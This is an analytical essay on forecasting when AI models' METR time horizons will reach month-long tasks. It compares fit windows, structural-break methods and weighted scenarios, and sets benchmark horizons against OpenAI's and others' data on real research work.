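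The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's curve was much steeper. It started at the faster pace of growth seen since 2024, and each doubling would take less time than the last. It reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model METR had measured by then, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of that.

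Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of roughly four hours in April 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted. By November the curve had risen to tasks that take people months. If that means at least two work-months, or 334 hours, the curve was more than 3.6 doublings too high. The 3.6 doublings are counted from 27 hours, which is a 50% horizon, and the gap from the shorter 80% horizon is larger. After GPT-5 came out, a member of the team had explained that the published curve simplified the underlying model, but accepted it as a fair basis for judging the forecast.

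Early results had seemed to favour the curve. Days after the team argued that the doubling time might be less than seven months, OpenAI released o3, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* counted OpenAI's newest models as support for the faster trend. It was far too soon to tell, because o3 came only 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from a horizon of 60 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives 71 minutes after 51 days and a four-month one gives 80, a difference too small for METR's measurements to resolve. o3's horizon was 110 minutes, which was above both projections.

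Another short-window forecast from 2025 used a doubling time of 3.45 months to project an 80% horizon of 98 minutes for that December. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, 1.9 doublings below the forecast. The 80% horizons recovered in 2026, so how accurate a fast trend looks can depend heavily on the month someone checks it.

None of these checks tests the most important forecasts, which are for when models will reach a one-month horizon. No public model has reached that horizon on METR's tasks, and the date originally forecast from the long window is still years away.

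### What a shorter window costs

A short window follows recent growth more closely but gives a noisier slope. For a least-squares line through models released on dates dᵢ, with independent errors of standard deviation σ in log2 horizon, the slope's standard error is

SE(b) = σ / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

Dropping early models shrinks the sum because it leaves fewer terms and makes the remaining ones smaller. If release dates are evenly spaced, halving the window cuts the sum to about an eighth and multiplies the standard error by about 2.8. In the table, a frontier model appears every 90 days, the true doubling time is 130 days, and each horizon has a standard error of half a doubling.

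| Models in window | Standard error of slope (doublings per day) | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00030 | 121 to 141 days |
| 8 | 0.00086 | 107 to 166 days |
| 4 | 0.00248 | 80 to 354 days |

If the growth rate is steady, the longest window is best. If the rate has changed, the long window has a bias that adding more models from the same years can't remove. Suppose the first eight of the 16 models follow a 200-day doubling time and the last eight a 100-day one. By symmetry, a line through all 16 has the average of the two slopes, which corresponds to a doubling time of 133 days. That slope is 0.0025 doublings per day below the recent one, three times the standard error of the slope from the eight-model window, so in this case a forecaster should drop the early models.

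A longer window can be the better choice when few models have come out since the break. If there are only four, adding the four before them biases the slope by half the difference between the old and new rates but cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds. If horizons now double every 100 days, the longer window has a smaller expected squared error as long as the earlier doubling time was below about 187 days. With eight models on each side of the break, that limit falls to about 119 days.

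### When data from before a break still help

Economists have worked out this trade-off more generally. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, a paper that appeared in a journal the following year, showed that the standard advice to use only data from after a break can be wrong. They wrote the expected squared error of a forecast as

σ² × (1 + B + E)

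where σ² is the variance of the noise after the break. The 1 is noise in the future observation itself, which no window can remove. B is the squared bias from including old data, and E is the error from estimating the coefficients with a limited sample. Starting the window earlier always raises B. It lowers E as long as the old data are no noisier than the new. The best window starts where the next old observation would add more to B than it takes off E.

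Older data are therefore most useful when the break is small, noise increased at the break, and few observations have arrived since. Horizon data partly meet the last two conditions, because METR has few models since 2024 and its measurements have become less precise near the top of the task range. But the break looks large, since most estimates show the growth rate roughly doubling.

On the simple calculation above, nine frontier models would be enough to justify the 2024 window, yet that window's rate did worst after January 2026. One reason may be Pesaran and Timmermann's explicit assumption that the forecaster knows no further break will occur during the forecast period. That is often reasonable for the one-step-ahead forecasts they study, but a forecast of when AI will do a year's work covers many new models, and growth could change again before any of them arrives. The calculation also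 ignores errors that recent models share.

In practice, the date and size of a break are also unknown. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of handling this on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, with 5,000 simulations for each setting. One method estimates the break date and uses only the data after it. Another calculates the best trade-off between bias and noise. Cross-validation holds back the latest observations and picks the window that would have predicted them best. Pooling averages forecasts from windows with different starting dates.

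Finding the break and discarding the earlier data worked well when the break was large. When it was small, methods that didn't try to date it usually did better, especially pooling. The explicit trade-off is the best method in theory, but it generally did slightly worse than using only post-break data because it relies on poor estimates of the break. With no break, using the full record worked best, but pooling and cross-validation increased the squared error by only two or three percent.

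Cross-validation needs more data than METR has. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest fitting at least two or three observations per coefficient, or four to six models for a line, and they reserve a quarter of the sample for testing. METR's TH1.1 fit to the full record has 14 frontier models. Reserving three or four and requiring at least five in each fit leaves only five or six possible starting points, which would be compared on just the three or four reserved models. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves also had too few independent test periods.

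### Evidence from older technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on a much larger scale. They collected historical costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each one, they made forecasts from many past dates, each time extrapolating the average rate of improvement over the previous five yearly changes. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which extended up to 20 years ahead, with actual costs.

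They treated log cost as a random walk with drift, so the forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past change for each step ahead. For a forecast τ steps ahead, based on m past changes, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly surprises. The term τ comes from surprises that haven't happened yet, and it remains even with an infinitely long record. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate, which the forecaster multiplies by the number of steps ahead. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K, and matters mainly when m is small. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors from many different technologies matched this pattern well once they allowed for surprises in neighbouring years being correlated.

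The formula gives a different view of short windows. Suppose each step lasts four months and the typical surprise per step is half a doubling. An evenly filled record ending in late 2026 would contain about 23 steps if it started in 2019, about 11 if it started in 2023, and about eight if it started in 2024.

| Window starts | Steps in record | Typical error one year ahead | Typical error two years ahead |
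|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23 | 0.97 doublings | 1.44 doublings |
| 2023 | 11 | 1.09 doublings | 1.70 doublings |
| 2024 | 8 | 1.20 doublings | 1.92 doublings |

Moving from the longest window to the shortest raises the two-year forecast error by only a third. Even a forecaster who knew the average rate exactly would have a typical error of 1.22 doublings, because most of the uncertainty comes from future surprises. If horizons behave like this, using recent data reduces accuracy less than the standard error of a fitted line suggests, but every window's published interval is too narrow.

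Horizons probably fall somewhere between a fixed trend and a random walk, and METR's record is much sparser before 2023 than the table assumes.

Farmer and Lafond didn't model structural breaks separately, but their historical data include several, so the errors they measured already reflect them. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is encouraging for trend extrapolation in general but less reassuring about AI, for two reasons.

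Their sample leaves out technologies that failed to improve, such as nuclear electricity, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which those would be. They also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest in their data, fell by an average of 0.84 natural-log units a year, with yearly surprises of 0.83. At 130.8 days per doubling, AI horizons grow by 1.94 units a year, more than twice as fast. If predictability keeps falling at that speed of improvement, an allowance of half a doubling every four months for surprises is too small.

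### Averaging, down-weighting and scenarios

Pooling the windows avoids having to choose one. An equal-weight average of the slopes from METR's three January windows gives a doubling time of 125 days. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a forecast of a 40-hour horizon on 20 November 2026, an error of 0.55 doublings. The 2019 and 2023 windows did slightly better on their own, but nobody knew in January which windows would do best, and pooling avoided the third window's error of 1.7 doublings.

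Forecasters can also keep every model but give old ones less weight. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, assign a different weight to each stretch between breaks. In their simulations, this gives smaller squared errors than a window with a hard cutoff. Unlike their method, exponential down-weighting doesn't need break dates, because each observation's weight shrinks steadily with age. For random walks with breaks, both exponential weighting and averaging over windows have lower bias than a single window, and smaller squared errors unless the break is very small.

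Down-weighting older models still requires choosing how fast the weights fall, which is equivalent to choosing a fit window. With a half-life of one year, GPT-2's weight in November 2026 would be about 1/215 of a new model's, but its influence on the slope would be much larger than that ratio suggests because its release date is so far from the others. The early record may therefore still have a noticeable effect under a half-life that seems to discard it.

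These methods combine past growth rates and can't use evidence about why growth changed. For forecasts several doublings ahead, it seems better to use a set of scenarios, each with a future growth rate and weighted by the forecaster's probability that this rate will hold. The weights are judgments, but using a single window also assigns weights, with 100% on that window's growth rate and zero on all others.

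This example forecasts when the horizon will reach one month, starting from 27 hours on 20 November 2026. A work-month is 167 hours, which is 2.63 doublings away. The middle scenario gets half the weight because the 2023 window's rate was the most accurate after January. The slow scenario gets more weight than the fast one because growth over the past year was slower than the 2024 window implied, and because the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning may be running out. Within each scenario, the starting horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, and the doubling time has a standard error of 10%.

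| Scenario | Weight | Doubling time | Central date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to the full-record rate | 30% | 196.5 days | April 2028 | November 2027 to September 2028 |
| Growth continues at the rate since 2023 | 50% | 130.8 days | October 2027 | July 2027 to February 2028 |
| Growth matches the rate since 2024 | 20% | 88.6 days | July 2027 | May to September 2027 |
| All three combined | 100% | – | November 2027 | June 2027 to June 2028 |

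The combined range is 347 days wide, compared with 189 days for the middle scenario and 285 for the slow one. The central dates alone span 284 days, twice the 142 days covered by METR's bootstrap interval for the 2023 window. For a work-year horizon, the central dates span 670 days, again twice the bootstrap interval's 335.

Changing the scenario weights moves the median date by months. Weights of 60% on the slow scenario, 30% on the middle one and 10% on the fast one give a median of late January 2028. Swapping the slow and fast weights gives mid-August 2027. None of the three scenarios includes a further speedup in growth, so anyone who expects AI to substantially accelerate its own development would need to add a fourth, which would mostly extend the range toward earlier dates.

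The forecast date also depends on whether the forecaster averages growth rates or dates. With the weights in the table, calculating a date from the average growth rate gives 1 November 2027. Averaging the three dates gives a date four weeks later, because a decrease in the growth rate delays the date by more than an equal increase brings it forward. Pooling the full distributions avoids this problem and also shows the spread.

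The window starting in 2023 is currently the most defensible single choice. It includes both the slow year after GPT-4 and the fast growth that followed, and it depends less than the other windows on GPT-2 or the latest record. One good result since January is weak evidence, though, so the choice needs regular testing. Forecasters can make that test fair by recording the window, starting horizon and task suite before the next measurements appear.

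### What forecasters do now

Published forecasts have used almost every option:

| Forecaster | Date | Basis for the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | Full record since 2019, with the 2024 window as an alternative |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Growth since 2024, with each doubling shorter than the last |
| Cotra | January 2026 | The 2019–2025 trend, adjusted slightly upwards |
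| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | The fast recent rate for now, then a return to a slower one in 2026 or 2027 |
| Cotra | February 2026 | The recent pace, starting from Opus 4.6 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Several extrapolations, influenced most by Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 |

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had expected a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a system that could take over AI research, in about 2030. He moved his median to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the project's latest update, all the group's forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

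The group says that METR's findings, if correct, put AI's speed-up of research inside a company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's horizon curve, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, was nevertheless too high by more than three doublings. In the original scenario, long horizons and faster research arrived together. If research has sped up without the expected horizons, horizons may be a poor guide to when AI can accelerate research, or METR may have overestimated the speed-up.

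The update relies heavily on a window of about a year of data from one developer. The group had reasons to react strongly. It had expected trends to slow down if anything, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that followed. It also tried many ways of extrapolating, and all of them pointed to much faster progress soon. But using several methods on the same recent points doesn't protect against errors in those points. Outsiders can't check those data because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra asking for more and better concrete evidence.

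Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that forecasters should have moved months earlier instead of waiting for one report. Cotra had the opposite problem in February, when she revised her forecast quickly after a striking new result and ended up further from the November measurement. Spreading weight across scenarios from the start reduces both mistakes, because a new result then shifts the weights a little instead of replacing one trend with another.

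## Benchmark dates and the automation of real work

An employer who wants to hand over a month of work usually needs better odds than the even chance that a one-month horizon represents. The work may also depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, and a computer may be unable to mark the result. Each of these shortens the horizon that applies. If the horizon on real work is the benchmark horizon divided by a fixed factor g, the date formula becomes

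date = start + D × (log2(H / H₀) + log2(g))

The gap delays arrival by log2(g) doublings for every target, so the delay in days is proportional to the doubling time D.

### A tenfold gap

Familiarity with a project could produce a large gap on its own, because someone who already knows the code would often finish much sooner than the newcomers METR times. The technology writer Ramez Naam says in his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR estimated this difference to be as much as tenfold. At tenfold, a 27-hour horizon covers tasks that take an experienced insider 2.7 hours, and an insider's work-month counts as 1,670 hours on METR's scale.

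Tenfold is 3.32 doublings. The table starts from 27 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Doubling time | Work-month on the benchmark | Delay from a tenfold gap | Insider's work-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | April 2028 | 653 days | February 2030 |
| 130.8 days | October 2027 | 435 days | January 2029 |
| 88.6 days | July 2027 | 294 days | April 2028 |

The benchmark dates span 284 days, and the insider dates span 642 days. Uncertainty about the fit window therefore matters more for forecasts of automation than for forecasts of the benchmark.

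All this assumes that the gap stays fixed, which it may not. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. At METR's TH1 doubling time since 2024, later models' 80% horizons should have taken a year to reach Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's nearly reached it in less than five months, probably in part because measurement error had exaggerated the gap.

### Reliability, kind of task and mess

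The success curve gives the gap between a model's 50% horizon and its horizon at a required success rate q. For a model with a steepness β of 1, about that of Mythos Preview, the horizon at q is the 50% horizon divided by the odds of success, q / (1 − q).

| Success rate needed | Gap | Doublings | Delay at 130.8 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4-fold | 2.0 | 262 days |
| 90% | 9-fold | 3.2 | 415 days |
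| 95% | 19-fold | 4.2 | 556 days |
| 99% | 99-fold | 6.6 | 867 days |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

The reliability an employer needs from an agent depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a four-hour task, and a person redoes the task whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, the person spends 150 minutes on average instead of 240. If checking takes two hours, the average is 250 minutes and delegation wastes time.

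The kind of task can matter even more. In METR's cross-domain study, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind those for software and mathematics. The doubling times were similar, so it is fair to describe this gap as fixed.

Messiness is harder to quantify. Witkin quotes Kwa and colleagues' own list of how their tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR reports that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

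### OpenAI's record of its own research

The most detailed public figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on its researchers' use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

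OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the series, had described the basic method in September. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome it could not establish or whose classification was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

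EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the method for November and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The trend could understate progress if researchers came to trust agents more and gave them harder tasks of the same length, or overstate it if they learned what agents are bad at and stopped delegating those tasks.

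Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The estimates are for August to October, and some categories may overlap.

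| Type of work | Estimated unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The odds of success are 11 times higher in the first row than in the last. If the tasks were equally long and β were 1, horizons would also differ by a factor of 11 within a single company's research. Shorter monitoring requests may explain some of the difference in odds.

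Agents that fail this often can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. But TechRadar also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, which makes checking more work.

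### Naam's case against the extrapolations

Naam argues from data like these that the horizon charts are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that the 80%-success horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

For comparison, Naam estimates benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The results are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. By the same standard, *AI 2027*'s curve is more than 100 times too high. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

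The two measures cover different tasks. METR gives agents complete instructions, while OpenAI's researchers ask for help with their current work and may leave out something a colleague would know. METR also timed people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take a person. The models may also differ, because Naam's benchmark figures are index-based estimates for leading models rather than METR measurements of the agents OpenAI's staff used.

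A nine-hour horizon on benchmarks and a 16-minute horizon on real requests can therefore both be correct. Naam's figures are a strong objection to reading METR's chart as a description of office work, a reading METR also warns against, but they don't show that the benchmark trend is wrong.

If real-work horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons but grow at the same rate, the gap delays automation by less than its size suggests. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 660 days at 130.8 days per doubling. Naam accepts that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings, so his case for much later dates depends on real-work horizons growing more slowly than benchmark horizons.

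OpenAI's two published bands allow a rough check on the doubling time. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the bands' midpoints and fitting a logistic curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. This implies a doubling time of 153 days, well within the range of doubling times from METR's fit windows.

Kinniment and colleagues measured a time horizon of 27 hours for public models, about 12 times OpenAI's October figure. In March, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 times OpenAI's figure, and its adjusted estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes was six times as high. The gap at a 50% success rate may therefore have narrowed slightly or doubled, depending on which March estimate is used.

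Naam's case looks better at 80% success. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of about 570 days. The horizon barely moved because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the curve shallower. But both horizons are far below two hours, where the data begin, and requests that no agent could fulfil would also flatten the curve. Such requests make little difference while agents fail most tasks, but they limit the success rate as agents improve. The table excludes an assumed share of these requests from both bands in both months.

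| Share of requests that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 570 days |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | about 280 days |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | about 180 days |

Naam says uncertainty about this adjustment hardly changes his conclusions. But in this two-band calculation, real work is improving either at a third of METR's full-record rate or slightly faster than that rate, depending on the adjustment.

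A difference in growth has a little more support. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, seven months at that pace should multiply the 80% horizon by 3.8, but even the 50% horizon on real tasks grew only 2.6-fold.

Seven months is too short to settle the question. METR's three January rates give between 1.1 and 2.4 doublings in that time. If OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks were each off by five percentage points, the doubling time calculated from that band alone, with β at 1, could be anywhere from 95 to 256 days. Naam's June-to-October comparison covers only four months. Google has published figures for just one period, so its data can't show a growth rate.

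The doubling time matters much more than the present size of the gap. Going from 16 minutes to a work-month requires 9.3 doublings, which would take 3.3 years at 130.8 days per doubling or 14.5 years at 570 days.

### Work that needs judgment

OpenAI's September method dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the work where success is a matter of judgment. METR tested models on some of that work in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

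METR concluded that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization, and that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The weakness is therefore not fixed, but these tests don't measure a doubling time for judgment.

There is reason to expect judgment to improve more slowly than coding. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and developers can get one quickly from a program that runs or a proof that checks. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If coding horizons double every 110 days, METR's November rate, while judgment horizons double every 196.5 days, the older rate, the ratio between the two horizons would grow 2.8-fold a year. A forecaster could not then add a fixed delay to the coding forecast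 and would have to use the slower rate for the whole calculation.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a longer experiment in which agents showed poor judgment. Researchers gave the agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars in computing credits. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, then abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with over half of their API budget unspent.

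Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. One reader pointed out that the software around the models may also have contributed to the failures. Still, these failures would be hard to find with a suite of well-specified tasks, because the agents' main mistake was in choosing what to pursue.

AI as Normal Technology also invokes Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If AI does half of a job's work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the job goes only about twice as fast. To make the job ten times faster, AI would have to do about 91% of the work. A horizon date for software tasks doesn't show when AI will reach that share, because the remaining work may be the part that needs context and judgment.
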